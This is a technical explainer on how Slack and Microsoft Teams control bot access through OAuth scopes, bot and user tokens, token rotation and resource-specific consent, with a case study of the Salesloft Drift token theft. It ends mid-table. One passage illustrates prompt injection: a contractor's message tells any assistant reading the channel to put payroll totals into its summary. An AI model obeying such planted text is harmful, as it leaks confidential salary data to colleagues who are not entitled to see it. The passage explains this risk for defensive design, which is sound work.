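# Identity and permission models for bots in Slack and Microsoft Teams

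## Workspaces, apps, tokens and scopes

Slack and Microsoft Teams are workplace messaging services where colleagues write to one another, share files and hold calls. Both also let software take part. For example, a code-hosting service can report in a conversation that a build has failed, and a language-model agent can read a week of discussion and answer questions about it. Much of this software comes from other companies, so each service needs a way to control what each program may read and write. The two services use much the same scheme, with different names for its parts.

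### Workspaces, tenants and channels

An organization that uses Slack has a workspace, a separate instance of the service with its own members, messages and administrators. Microsoft's counterpart is the tenant, which *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes as a dedicated instance of Microsoft 365 that contains one organization's users, applications and data. A tenant covers more than a workspace because Teams is only one product in Microsoft 365. The tenant also contains mail, calendars and stored files, and a permission granted to a Teams app may cover those too.

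Most conversation in a Slack workspace happens in channels. Any full member can find, read and join a public channel, and its messages appear in every member's searches. Only people added by an existing member can join a private channel or find its messages in search. Direct messages go to one or more people outside any channel. Slack advises customers to use public channels whenever possible, so much of what a company writes in Slack may be open to all its employees.

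Slack offers guest accounts for contractors, interns and clients. Guests cannot browse public channels and see only the channels that someone has assigned to their account. Slack automatically adds every full member, but not guests, to the general channel.

Teams has an extra layer, because each channel belongs to a team. Everyone in the team can read its standard channels, private channels are limited to some of its members, and shared channels can include people from outside it. A standard channel may therefore be open to only ten people, whereas a public channel in Slack is open to the whole workspace. Teams also has one-to-one and group chats, which correspond roughly to Slack's direct messages.

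### Apps and bot users

An app is software that a developer has registered with the platform and that someone has installed in a workspace or tenant. It usually runs on the developer's servers. The platform notifies the app when something happens in a conversation, and the app sends the platform a request to read or post something.

To register an app, the developer submits a manifest, a short file that lists the app's web address, the permissions it needs and the events it should be notified of, but does not submit the code. As Chen, Gao and colleagues point out in *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*, this means that Slack, Microsoft and the customer can see which data an app requests but cannot inspect what it does with a message once the message has reached the app's servers. The developer can also change that behaviour at any time, so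 the permission system has to restrict access before the data leaves the platform.

A bot user is the account under which an app appears in conversations as itself. It is only one part of the app, though people often call the whole app a "bot". Chen and colleagues list three roles that one app can play at once. It can add features to the workspace, as Google's Slack app does when someone types `/gcal` to see their schedule. It can chat through its bot user, which people can message or invite to a channel much as they would a colleague. It can also act as a person's delegate. Dropbox's Slack app, for instance, can share a file on a user's behalf, and colleagues see a file that seems to come from that user. An app that works only as a delegate may not need a bot user, so a list of the bots in a channel may omit some of the software that can read it.

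### Installing an app with OAuth

Both platforms grant permissions through OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol that lets people give software limited access to an account without giving it their password. A scope is a named permission for one kind of action or data, such as reading messages in private channels. An app starts with no access, according to Slack's *Scopes*, and can do only what its scopes allow.

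The sequence in Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* runs as follows:

1. The app sends the person's browser to a Slack address. The link contains the app's public identifier, its client ID, and the list of scopes it wants.
2. Slack shows the person what the app would be able to see and do. The person approves or refuses.
3. After an approval, Slack sends the browser back to the app's own address with a temporary code, which expires after ten minutes.
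4. The app's server sends that code to Slack together with the client secret, a password that belongs to the app. Slack replies with a token, a long secret string, and a list of the scopes attached to it.
5. From then on the app includes the token in every request.

In the fourth step, the app has to prove that it holds both the right code and the secret before Slack sends the token. The code passes through a browser, where somebody else might copy it, but it is useless without the secret. The app can also put its own value in the first link and treat any reply without the same value as a forgery.

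A Slack token is a bearer token, so whoever presents it gets the access attached to it. It works until someone revokes it, for example by uninstalling the app, unless the developer has turned on token rotation, which replaces it with short-lived tokens. If a person goes through the authorization sequence again and approves more scopes, Slack adds them to the existing ones. Removing a scope requires revoking the token and starting again.

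Who approves the app in step two depends on the organization and the permission. According to Slack, any member can install apps in a workspace by default, though administrators can restrict this. Microsoft lets users consent to many permissions over their own data but requires an administrator to approve others, including any permission that an app uses without a signed-in user.

When Chen and colleagues examined Slack and Microsoft Teams, using app listings they collected in 2021, an installer had to accept every permission an app requested or reject the app. Slack now lets developers mark some scopes as optional, and installers can decline only those.

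### The two-level check

A token identifies who is making a request and which permissions apply to it. Ussery (2026), writing as a Slack engineer, describes Slack's tokens this way in *Bot and user tokens explained*. In Slack, the requester is either the app's bot user or a person who authorized the app. Microsoft similarly distinguishes between an app acting as itself and an app acting for a signed-in user.

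Slack and Microsoft define scopes in advance, by kind of resource, so no scope in Slack's list is specific to one company's payroll channel. Chen and colleagues found that both platforms therefore check a request twice. The platform first checks whether the token's scopes cover the kind of action requested, and then whether the app can access the particular channel, chat or file.

To read a message in a private Slack channel, an app acting as its bot user needs the `groups:history` scope, and somebody must also have added the app to that channel. Developers can tell which check failed from the error. When an app calls `conversations.history`, the method that fetches a conversation's past messages, Slack returns `missing_scope` if the token lacks the right scope and can return `not_in_channel` if the token has the scope but no access to the channel.

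Microsoft's standard illustration concerns files. An app holds the permission `Files.Read.All` on behalf of a user named Tom. Despite the "All", Microsoft explains, the app can read only the files that Tom can already open, whether he created them, received them from a colleague or has access through a team. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* calls this overlap between the app's rights and the user's the "effective permission". The same idea covers both platforms:

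effective access = what the scopes allow ∩ what the acting identity can reach

The sign ∩ stands for intersection, the items that belong to both sets. Each item is a pair made up of an action and the thing it acts on, such as (read, #payroll). The scope `groups:history` puts the pair (read, c) into the first set for every private channel c in the workspace, but the second set contains that pair only if the acting identity can get into c. To read a private channel's history, an app therefore needs both the scope and an acting identity with access to the channel.

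What an app can read depends on the identity it acts under as well as its scopes. In Slack, a bot token can read only conversations that the bot belongs to, while a token that acts for a person can read that person's private conversations and every public channel, including those the person never joined. In Teams, a bot in a channel normally receives only the messages that mention it by name, unless it has a separate grant for the rest, according to Microsoft's *Conversation basics*. When an app holds `Files.Read.All` as itself, with nobody signed in, Microsoft lets it read any file in the organization, so the scope is the only limit on its access.

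The two sets are also not entirely independent. Slack's `chat:write.public` scope lets an app post in public channels it has not joined, so it widens what the bot user can reach. The formula is a good guide to how the platforms work, but someone judging a particular app still has to look up the rule for each kind of token and conversation.

### An example company

Suppose a company has 100 staff and three channels. One outside contractor works on a project there and has a guest account.

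| Channel | Kind | Members | Ana | Ben | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #general | public | all 100 staff | yes | yes | no |
| #payroll | private | 5 staff | yes | no | no |
| #project-x | private | 11 staff and the contractor | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose a company's Slack workspace has a public channel, #general, and two private channels, one of which is #project-x. The company installs an app and grants its bot user the `groups:history` scope, which lets the app read private channels the bot has joined. A member of #project-x then adds the bot to that channel. The app can now read #project-x, but not the other private channel, because the bot isn't a member. It can't read #general either, because the bot hasn't joined it and reading public channels requires a different scope, `channels:history`.

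If the app holds `groups:history` on Ana's behalf, it can read #payroll and #project-x, because Ana can. If it holds the same scope on Ben's behalf, it can read only #project-x. The code and the scope are identical in all three cases, and only the acting identity differs.

The company would need a slightly different setup in Teams. A private channel can include only people who already belong to its team, so if all three channels were in one team, the contractor would have to join that team and could then read #general. The simplest fix is to give #project-x its own team. #payroll could stay a private channel, and the company could add apps to it, although Microsoft did not open private channels to apps in general until 2026.

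### From build alerts to agents

The usual standard for judging such grants is least privilege, which Microsoft defines as giving users and applications access only to the data and operations they need for their jobs. In an example from Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*, an app that lists a person's chats without showing the messages should request `Chat.ReadBasic` rather than the broader `Chat.Read`.

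This is easy to apply to a bot that posts build alerts, which needs only permission to write and a place in one channel. It reads nothing, and its developer fixed the format of its messages in advance. Someone who stole its token could post false alerts and other unwanted messages but could not read the company's conversations. Microsoft still groups these notification bots with bots that use AI to understand language and carry out tasks.

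A bot that summarizes and acts is harder to fit into the formula. Nobody knows in advance which channels it will need to read to answer the next question, so there is always a reason to grant it more access than any single task requires. It also moves information between places. Suppose an agent uses Ana's access, and she asks it to post a cost estimate for the project. The agent takes salary figures from #payroll and posts them in #project-x. The platform checks and allows both requests because Ana may read #payroll and write in #project-x, but Ben and the contractor can now see what their colleagues earn. The formula covers each request separately and has no term for what happens to the text in between.

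Ana's agent is also exposed to prompt injection, in which a language model follows an instruction placed in the text it reads. The contractor cannot open #payroll, but can write a message in #project-x telling any assistant that reads it to include the payroll totals in its next summary. If Ana's agent complies, it uses a valid token with sufficient scopes. The build-alert bot was not exposed to this because it did not read messages. Even a contractor who intends no harm could paste a customer's email into the channel for discussion, and that email could contain the same instruction.

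## Bot tokens and user tokens in Slack

A Slack app uses a bot token, which begins with `xoxb-`, to act as its bot user, and a user token, which begins with `xoxp-`, to act as a person who has authorized it. An app can hold both kinds, and its developer chooses which to use for each request. The choice determines what the app can read, whose name colleagues see on its messages, and how much a thief could do with a stolen token.

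### What each token can reach

An app usually has one bot token in a workspace, no matter who installed it, but it can have many user tokens. When an app asks for user scopes, Slack issues a token for the installer and for each other person who authorizes the app, according to Slack's *Tokens*. In the example company, an app that all 100 staff had authorized would hold 100 user tokens. Each token would give access only to what one person can see, but with the right scopes the app's server could use them together to read every private channel that any employee belongs to.

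| | Bot token (`xoxb-`) | User token (`xoxp-`) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts as | the app's bot user | the person who authorized the app |
| Can read, given the right scopes | conversations the bot belongs to | that person's conversations and all public channels |
| Name on its messages | the app's | the person's |
| Methods that accept it | a restricted set | include some that reject bot tokens |
| After the installer leaves | keeps working | the installer's token stops working |

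Salesforce, which owns Slack, describes the limit on methods in *Permission Scopes*. Certain operations on user profiles, for example, need a user token, according to Nango, a company that sells software for connecting apps. If an app sends a token type that the method does not accept, Slack returns the error `not_allowed_token_type`.

When the company deactivates Ana's account, her user token stops working and Slack answers further requests with `token_revoked`. A bot token keeps working even if Ana installed the app. In Slack's older "classic" apps, an installer's departure could also remove slash commands and incoming webhooks, the web addresses through which outside programs post messages. Both now belong to the bot user, according to Slack's *Migrating classic apps*. This makes bots more reliable, but deactivating an employee's account does not remove the bots that person installed.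 An administrator has to find and uninstall any that nobody needs.

Slack also has a workflow token (`xwfp-`), which falls between the two. It is a short-lived kind of bot token that an app can use while running a step in a workflow, a series of automated steps that someone starts in Slack. The token lets the bot see some private channels it has not joined, which Slack calls "borrowed visibility". If Ana starts a workflow in #payroll, or starts it elsewhere and picks #payroll in the workflow's form, the bot can see #payroll because Ana is a member. If Ben, who is not a member, started the same workflow, the bot would get no access to #payroll. The token expires when the step ends or after 15 minutes, whichever comes first, and it never lets the bot act as Ana. Her user token would give the app access to all her channels for as long as the token lasts.

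The remaining kinds have narrower uses. App-level tokens (`xapp-`) represent an app across every organization that has installed it, and only a few methods accept them. Configuration tokens create apps and change their settings. Service tokens are user tokens for Slack's command-line tool, and they need some care because they never expire and developers cannot rotate them. Some companies may still have tokens from Slack's early custom integrations. These tokens have the full access of whoever created them, and Slack no longer recommends using them.

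### One message sent with each token

Suppose the example company installs an app called Scribe. Its bot user belongs to #project-x and to no other channel, and Ana has authorized the app to act for her. Both tokens have the `chat:write` scope. Slack once had separate scopes for posting as a bot and posting as a user, but `chat:write` replaced both, according to Slack's *chat:write scope*. Scribe sends this request to post in #project-x:

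```
POST https://slack.com/api/chat.postMessage
Authorization: Bearer xoxb-...
Content-Type: application/json

{"channel": "C0PROJECTX", "text": "The cost estimate is ready."}
```

When Scribe posts with its bot token, colleagues see a message from Scribe. If the developer uses Ana's user token (`xoxp-`) instead and changes nothing else, they see a message from Ana. As Ussery explains, Slack treats the action as if Ana had performed it.

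The token also changes where the app can post. These results follow from the rules in Slack's *chat.postMessage method*:

| Destination | Scribe's bot token | Ana's user token |
|---|---|---|
| #project-x | works | works |
| #payroll | fails until a member adds the bot | works |
| #general | fails unless the bot joins or has `chat:write.public` | works |
| A public channel that neither has joined | fails unless the bot has `chat:write.public` | fails with `not_in_channel` |
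| Ana's direct messages with Ben | fails unless someone uses a Scribe shortcut or slash command there | works |

Scribe's bot can still write to Ben in a direct conversation of its own, which Slack opens if it does not already exist.

Reading and posting follow different rules in public channels. Ana's token can read public channels even where it cannot post. With `chat:write.public`, the bot can post in a public channel it has not joined, but it cannot read the replies.

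Readers cannot tell from the name on a message which token the app used. If the bot token also has the `chat:write.customize` scope, Scribe can choose a name and picture for each message, so it can post as "Ana" without holding her token. Slack tells developers to do this only with the person's permission and in response to something the person did. But the posting method takes the name as ordinary text, so colleagues have to rely on the developer to follow that rule. The false name gives Scribe no extra access, and Scribe still cannot post in #payroll.

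Other apps can see more about who posted a message than the displayed name. When someone posts in #project-x, Slack sends each app that subscribes to the channel's messages an event, a structured record of what happened. The standard example in Slack's *message event* has a `user` field with the ID of the account that posted, and no `bot_id`. For messages from a current app's bot, Slack's *bot_message message* directs developers to the fields `bot_id` and `bot_profile`. The `bot_id` identifies the bot even if the message shows a different name. Messages from classic apps have the subtype `bot_message`. The record also contains a value called `is_bot`, which describes the installation that receives the event, not the account that posted. It is `false` in Slack's own example of a bot's message.

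A message that Scribe sends with Ana's token is harder to classify. Slack presents `bot_id` and `bot_profile` as signs that a bot sent a message, but gives no equivalent rule for identifying software that posts as a person. A developer can therefore treat a `bot_id` as evidence that software sent a message, but not treat its absence as evidence that a person typed it. For example, if a finance app accepts a message from Ana in #payroll as approval for a payment, any app that holds her user token with `chat:write` could send that approval.

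### When an app needs a user token

Slack advises developers to start with bot tokens, and its migration guide recommends choosing the bot scope when in doubt. Ussery's main reason is that a bot keeps working after people leave the company. Slack's *Less Is More* adds that user scopes "carry more weight" because they give access through a real person's identity and permissions. Slack also expects administrators to approve an app more readily if it acts independently of its installer, but offers no figures.

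Ussery lists four cases that call for a user token:

- The message should appear under the person's own name.
- The app has to read conversations that the person can see but the bot has not joined.
- The app changes the person's own settings, such as a profile or status.
- The app needs something that depends on the person's role, such as a channel open only to administrators.

Developers can sometimes let an app read messages without a user token by asking members to add its bot to the relevant channels. That works for an app that summarizes #project-x every Friday, but not for an assistant that should search everything a user can see, because the user would have to add the bot to every private channel they belong to, which would also bring it into the other members' conversations.

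A bot token can give broader access than a user token. A bot that people have added to 50 private channels can read more confidential discussion than an app using the token of a new employee who belongs to two. Slack's advice makes the most sense for an app with a fixed job in a few channels.

Moving from user tokens to bot tokens later is also hard. Ussery warns that it requires every user to authorize the app again. When Ana approved the app's user scopes, she let it act as her, but she did not approve a separate bot user with its own scopes. The developer therefore cannot convert her token and has to send her through the OAuth sequence again. Adding user scopes to an app that already has a bot is easier, because the bot keeps working for people who never grant them.

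Developers of classic apps had the same problem when they moved to Slack's current model. Slack could convert their tokens automatically only in the workspace where the developer had built the app. For other workspaces, it suggested sending users a direct message with a new installation link. New authorization is not enough either. If Scribe had originally used only user tokens, its new bot would not be in #payroll or #project-x until members added it. The developer would also need to revoke the old user tokens, which would otherwise keep working.

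### Expiry, rotation and revocation

Slack's *Using token rotation* tells developers to store tokens in a database or another secure store and keep them out of the app's code. Programmers share and copy code, and anyone who gets a copy can read the tokens written in it.

Developers can limit the damage from a leak by turning on token rotation, since tokens otherwise never expire. It works as follows:

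1. The app exchanges its long-lived token for a new access token that lasts 12 hours and a refresh token, a second secret that serves only to obtain more tokens.
2. Before the 12 hours are up, the app sends Slack the refresh token together with its client ID and client secret.
3. Slack returns a new access token and a new refresh token. It cancels the used refresh token after a short grace period.
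4. The app stores the new pair and repeats the exchange for as long as it stays installed.

The previous access token remains valid until its 12 hours run out, unless the app revokes it, and Slack allows at most two active access tokens at a time. An app that reuses its first refresh token fails at the second refresh. Developers cannot turn token rotation off once they have turned it on.

A thief who copies only a rotating access token can use it for at most 12 hours, and one who copies only the refresh token cannot use it in this exchange without the client secret. But the app needs both tokens and the secret to keep running, so someone who breaks into its servers may find all three and keep requesting new tokens.

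Programs on people's own computers cannot keep a client secret, because every user has a copy of the program. For these programs, Slack supports an OAuth extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The program generates a random value for each sign-in and first sends Slack a scrambled form of it. It later sends the original value, which proves that the program requesting the token is the one that began the sign-in. Slack's *PKCE is now generally available!* (2026) announced that all developers could use this option. If Slack returns the user to the program through a custom address such as `myApp://auth`, the program always receives rotating tokens. Refresh tokens for apps that use PKCE expire after 30 days.

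Desktop sign-ins of this kind cannot request bot scopes. An assistant that runs on Ana's laptop and connects this way therefore uses her access and has no Slack identity of its own.

Token rotation also changes what `auth.revoke` does. Without rotation, it usually cancels the whole authorization, and the user or team has to reinstall the app. With rotation, according to Slack, it cancels one token and leaves the app installed, so Slack continues to deliver events and can still issue new tokens. Revoking a stolen access token may not be enough if the thief also has the refresh token and client secret. `apps.uninstall` removes the app and revokes every token for that installation.

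### The Salesloft Drift theft

In 2025 an attacker stole tokens from Salesloft, which held them for many customers. Salesloft sells Drift, a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Customers can connect Drift to their sales records in Salesforce and to other services, including Slack, and Drift stores tokens for those connections.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the attack. Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded material from several repositories. The attacker then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

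From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attacker used those tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were valid, so the attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's platform. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data service Snowflake.

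On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. So the connection already used refresh tokens, but the thefts had still gone on for at least ten days.

The evidence about Slack is weaker. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported that valid Slack tokens were among those stolen and attributed this to Google, but Google's advisory does not name Slack. Salesloft at first believed that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

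Clari/Salesloft told customers that Salesforce had disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and the marketing product Pardot as a precaution. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) dates the disconnection from its own platform to 04:09 UTC on 28 August and does not mention Slack. None of these notices reports that anyone used a stolen token to read or post Slack messages. The confirmed thefts were of Salesforce data and email. Customers who had connected Drift to Slack temporarily lost that connection and had good reason to assume that the token was no longer safe.

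Salesloft later replaced its centrally managed client keys, which made all the affected OAuth tokens useless. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke each key themselves.

Customers also had to work out whether anyone had used their credentials. A request with a stolen token can look much like the app's normal traffic. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack told Krebs on Security that this kind of attack often escapes notice because the attacker stays within access the company has already granted. Salesloft therefore published the network addresses that Drift normally uses, so that customers could search their logs for successful connections from any other address.

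If the attacker had used Slack tokens in the same way, the harm would have depended on the kind of token and its scopes. A token for a bot that only posts alerts would have let the attacker post messages but not read them. A salesperson's user token with scopes to read messages would have let the attacker search that person's private conversations and every public channel for the same passwords and keys. If that token also had `chat:write`, the attacker could have written to colleagues under the salesperson's name.

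## Slack scopes and the move to granular permissions

Slack's scope names follow a pattern, so an administrator can tell much of what an app may do from the scopes it requests. The names can also mislead; `channels:read`, for example, does not let an app read messages. Before 2019 the list of scopes was less informative, because an app with a bot user requested one broad scope called `bot`.

### How to read a scope name

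Most scope names consist of an object, a colon and an action. Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes* lists three actions: `read` lets an app see information about the object, `write` lets it create, edit or delete the object, and `history` lets it read a conversation's message archive. An app with `channels:read` can list the workspace's channels, but it needs `channels:history` to read the messages in them.

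There are four history scopes, one for each kind of conversation:

| Scope | Messages it covers |
|---|---|
| `channels:history` | public channels |
| `groups:history` | private channels |
| `im:history` | direct messages |
| `mpim:history` | group direct messages |

All four scopes work with `conversations.history` and with `conversations.replies`, which fetches the messages in a thread. They also cover events, which include new messages, edits and deletions, according to Slack's *channels:history scope*. Deleting a message in Slack does not remove any copy the app has stored.

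The same scope can expose different conversations depending on the token. PagerDuty, which sells software that alerts engineers to faults, uses `im:history` with a bot token. According to its *Slack Permission Changelog*, this lets PagerDuty read direct messages sent to its own app. On Ana's user token, `im:history` would also cover her direct messages with Ben.

Some scope names have a qualifier after a dot. `chat:write.public` lets an app post in public channels it has not joined, and `chat:write.customize` lets it change the name on its messages. Both extend `chat:write`, which the app must also request.

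A qualifier can also narrow a scope. Slack's *search:read.mpim scope* describes a permission that lets AI features search only group direct messages. The user must consent in Slack before the search works and can withdraw consent later. Here `read` does give access to message contents, so the action word alone does not reliably show what a scope allows.

Slack has dropped the older endings `:user` and `:bot`, which showed whose name an action would appear under. A few scopes, such as `commands` for slash commands, have never followed the pattern.

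### The old `bot` scope

Slack introduced apps with OAuth scopes in November 2015 and now calls apps of that generation "classic apps". To add a bot user to a classic app, a developer requested the `bot` scope, which granted a fixed set of permissions even if the bot did not need all of them.

The bundle let a bot post messages, including in public channels it had not joined, and choose a different name or icon for them. It also covered voice and video calls and `remote_files`, a set of permissions, used by few bots, for files stored outside Slack. The bot could connect to Slack's Real Time Messaging (RTM) interface, which streams events over an open connection. Slack describes that stream as "undiscerning" compared with the newer Events API, where developers choose which events to receive.

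A classic bot that only posted build alerts could therefore also receive the messages posted in its channel. But the `bot` scope did not give it access to every private channel. As Slack's *Legacy bot users* explains, people still had to invite the bot into individual channels after installing it.

Slack opened a public test of granular permissions on 22 October 2019. Elliott (2019), then head of Slack's platform business, wrote in *Introducing a dramatically upgraded Slack app toolkit* that the old set of permissions might be "more permissive than customers want or developers need". Developers could now request each bot scope separately, including those for posting in public channels without joining them and for changing the name on a message.

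The change also allowed bots to request permissions that had previously required a user token, and `channels:join` let them enter public channels without an invitation. A bot with granular permissions may therefore have more access than a classic one, although the installer can see each permission in the list.

Slack's migration tool ticks every permission from the old `bot` bundle by default, so an app's access narrows only if the developer unticks the unnecessary ones. Slack cannot determine which scopes an app needs, so the developer has to check every method and event the app uses. The app keeps working if every scope stays ticked, but removing too many causes errors. In 2026 Slack still listed requesting scopes "just in case" as a common developer mistake.

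### The postponed retirement of classic apps

Slack began by restricting classic apps in its Marketplace, the public directory of Slack apps, and later stopped developers from creating new ones. Slack's *Discontinuing support for legacy custom bots and classic apps* gives most of the history:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | Slack launches classic apps with OAuth scopes |
| October 2019 | Slack launches apps with granular permissions |
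| December 2020 | The Marketplace stops accepting new classic apps |
| May 2022 | The Marketplace requires granular permissions |
| June 2024 | Developers can no longer create classic apps |
| March 2025 | Legacy custom bots, an older kind built for one workspace, stop working |
| December 2025 | Slack pauses the retirement of classic apps |

In September 2024 Slack announced that existing classic apps would stop working a year later. It soon moved the date to 31 March 2026 in *Legacy bots and classic apps deprecation timeline adjustment* (2024), then to 25 May 2026. It postponed the date again, to 16 November 2026, in *Classic apps deprecation timeline adjustment* (2025). On 8 December 2025 Slack paused the retirement in *Classic apps deprecation paused*, citing feedback from customers and developers.

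As of December 2026, Slack still lists the retirement date for classic apps as "On hold". Some of its developer pages still show the old date, November 2026.

The migration required work from both developers and customers. Daniel Doubrovkine, who ran many Slack bots, found it difficult because his bots relied on the RTM interface, which granular apps cannot use. Atlassian told Slack administrators to upgrade the permissions of the app for Confluence, its documents product, by 28 January 2021, when the old version would stop working.

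A workspace may therefore still contain bots with the old bundle of permissions. Administrators can find classic apps under the "Deprecations" tab in Slack's settings. They should also check apps that have moved to the new model, because a classic bot token keeps working after someone installs the granular version in the same workspace. Until someone revokes the old token, the app can hold both sets of permissions, even though the new consent screen lists only the shorter, granular set.

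### Scopes for three bots

Suppose the example company wants three bots. Digest receives a daily summary from an outside program and posts it in #general. Recap summarizes the private channel #project-x every Friday and posts the result there. Staff ask Guide questions by mentioning its name in a channel, and it answers using the messages in all public channels.

| Scope | Digest | Recap | Guide | What the scope adds |
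|---|---|---|---|---|
| `chat:write` | yes | yes | yes | posting in the bot's conversations |
| `groups:history` | no | yes | no | messages in private channels the bot belongs to |
| `channels:read` | no | no | yes | the list of public channels |
| `channels:join` | no | no | yes | joining public channels without an invitation |
| `channels:history` | no | no | yes | messages in public channels the bot belongs to |
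| `app_mentions:read` | no | no | yes | messages that mention the bot |

Digest needs only `chat:write` and membership in #general. Slack uses almost the same example to illustrate least privilege and notes that such an app does not need `channels:read`. Digest cannot read the company's messages, but `chat:write` does not restrict it to #general, so someone who stole its token could also send employees direct messages.

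The company could restrict Digest further by using the `incoming-webhook` scope instead. The person installing the app chooses the one channel the webhook can post to, in this case #general. Someone who stole only the webhook's URL could post false summaries there but nowhere else.

Recap needs `groups:history` to read #project-x and `chat:write` to post its summary. A member also has to add it to the channel. Recap can then read the whole archive of #project-x, even though each summary covers only one week.

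A more useful summary may require more scopes. Slack's message records identify authors by account ID, so Recap needs `users:read` to look up their names. According to a 2016 programming book from Packt, this scope gives access to the full list of users in the workspace. Recap could therefore look up all 100 staff, although it only needs to name the 12 people in #project-x. To summarize attached documents as well, it needs `files:read`.

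Guide has the broadest access. It can find public channels with `channels:read`, join them with `channels:join`, and read them with `channels:history`, so it can read every public channel, including those staff create later, without anyone adding it. A company that follows Slack's advice to use public channels whenever possible would give Guide access to much of its internal discussion.

If someone adds Guide to #project-x so that the project team can ask it questions, `app_mentions:read` lets it read only the messages that mention it, so it does not need `groups:history`. If staff should also be able to ask questions privately, Guide needs `im:history` to read the direct messages they send it.

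Commercial apps often combine several such functions. The company incident.io, which sells software for managing outages, requests `chat:write.public` so that it can announce an outage in channels it has not joined, according to *What Slack permissions and access scopes do you require?*. PagerDuty added scopes as its product changed, including `im:history` in March 2025, partly so that people could ask its app for help directly, and `files:read` that December, to analyze files for its recommendations.

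PagerDuty made `files:read` optional and requests it only from customers who turn on the relevant settings. Hernandez explains in *Give users the power to choose* that administrators can decide which of an app's optional scopes their users may grant.

### What a scope cannot specify

Recap's job involves only #project-x, but its scope covers private channels in general. If Ana later adds it to #payroll, it can read that channel under the same permission.

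This also makes it hard to separate reading from posting. Suppose the company wants Recap to read #project-x but post its summaries in a private channel for managers. A manager has to add the bot to that channel so that it can post. `groups:history` then lets it read the managers' conversation too, because Slack has no way to grant the scope for #project-x alone.

Slack once tested a design that could tie permissions to a channel. Its "workspace apps" entered a developer preview in August 2017. Slack's *OAuth flow changes for workspace token preview apps* (2018) describes a new option that let an app request its scopes for a single channel, which the user chose during installation. To add another channel, the app sent the user through the process again. With this option, Recap could have requested access to only #project-x.

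Slack never fully released workspace apps. It ended the preview in October 2018 and shut down the remaining apps in August 2021. Slack's *Goodbye, workspace apps* (2021) told developers that channel membership and narrow scopes would now limit what their apps could access, but did not explain why Slack had abandoned the earlier design. The `incoming-webhook` scope still applies to one chosen channel, but only allows posting.

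Scopes also don't limit who may receive the information. Guide could pass messages from #general to the contractor in #project-x, much as Ana's agent passed on the salary figures. Removing `chat:write` would prevent this, but Guide could then no longer answer anyone.

Apps can use the same scope for different purposes. Atlassian's *Slack apps scopes reference* explains that its app for Jira, a task tracker, uses `channels:history` partly to suggest who should take on a task, based on the people in a thread. The incident.io app uses the same scope to read messages in outage channels, including pinned ones.

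Slack's Marketplace reviewers ask developers to justify each scope, but the app's token does not record the justification. Suppose a developer requests `channels:history` to read pinned messages and later decides to send whole conversations to a language model. The app needs no new Slack scope, so the change would not trigger a new permission request. Slack forbids developers from training language models on Slack data, whatever scopes they hold.

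Scopes also don't limit how much an app may read. Slack advises developers that an app which only reads channel messages does not need access to all conversation history. Developers can follow this advice by leaving out the history scopes for private channels and direct messages. But an app that reacts to new messages in public channels needs `channels:history`, which also lets it fetch any number of old messages, though Slack's rate limits may slow this down.

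## Delegated, application and resource-specific permissions in Teams

Resource-specific consent (RSC) in Teams can give an app access to a single team, chat or meeting. Slack planned something similar, which would have let an app hold scopes for a single channel, but abandoned it. RSC covers only some of what a Teams app can do. Other permissions apply across Microsoft 365, so an administrator has to look in two places to find out what an app can read.

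### The manifest and Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's *Permissions in Teams app* says that an app's permissions are specified in its manifest and in Microsoft Entra ID, the service that manages a tenant's accounts and signs in people and programs. The manifest describes the app to Teams, declares that it has a bot, and lists the resource-specific consent (RSC) permissions it requests. Entra holds the app's permissions for Microsoft Graph, the main interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft 365.

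Programs that never appear in Teams also use Graph permissions, but an RSC permission makes sense only for an app that someone can add to a team or chat, or install for themselves. Microsoft's *Grant RSC permissions to your app* therefore tells developers to declare RSC permissions in the manifest and says they need not copy their Graph permissions there. The manifest also contains the app's Entra ID number, which links it to the app's Entra registration. Each Teams app needs its own registration, because apps that share one fail to install or run.

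Some access requires no permission in either place. According to Microsoft's *Understand the permissions of and the information accessed by Teams apps*, a bot can retrieve the names and email addresses of a team's members and a list of the team's channels as soon as someone installs it. Teams also notifies it when people join or leave the team, and it can send direct messages to members who have never contacted it. Even a bot that only posts build alerts can therefore collect a list of everyone in the team.

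### Application objects and service principals

When a developer registers an app, Entra creates an application object, the app's one global record. It stays in the developer's tenant and describes, among other things, the resources the app might need. Every tenant that uses the app has a service principal, a local record based on the application object. The service principal is the app's identity in that tenant and receives the permissions the tenant grants.

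Microsoft illustrates this with a personnel app built by Adatum and used by two other companies, Contoso and Fabrikam. When Contoso's administrator consents to the app, Entra creates a service principal in Contoso's tenant and assigns it the permissions the administrator granted. Fabrikam has a separate service principal with its own permissions, so Contoso can withdraw a permission without affecting Fabrikam.

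In Slack, one bot user serves as both the name colleagues see and the identity whose channel memberships Slack checks. Microsoft separates these roles. Colleagues see the bot, but the Graph permissions belong to the service principal, and an app can have a service principal without having a bot. (Microsoft has a separate scheme, Entra Agent ID, for the identities of language-model agents.)

### Three ways to read a channel

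Suppose the example company moves to Teams and gives #project-x its own team. Recap, the bot that summarizes the project every Friday, now needs to fetch the week's messages from one of that team's channels. It sends this request to Graph:

```
GET /teams/{team-id}/channels/{channel-id}/messages
```

Graph returns 20 messages at a time by default and up to 50 if the app asks for more. Microsoft's *List channel messages* gives the permissions that allow the request. Recap could use any of these:

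| | Delegated `ChannelMessage.Read.All` | Application `ChannelMessage.Read.All` | RSC `ChannelMessage.Read.Group` |
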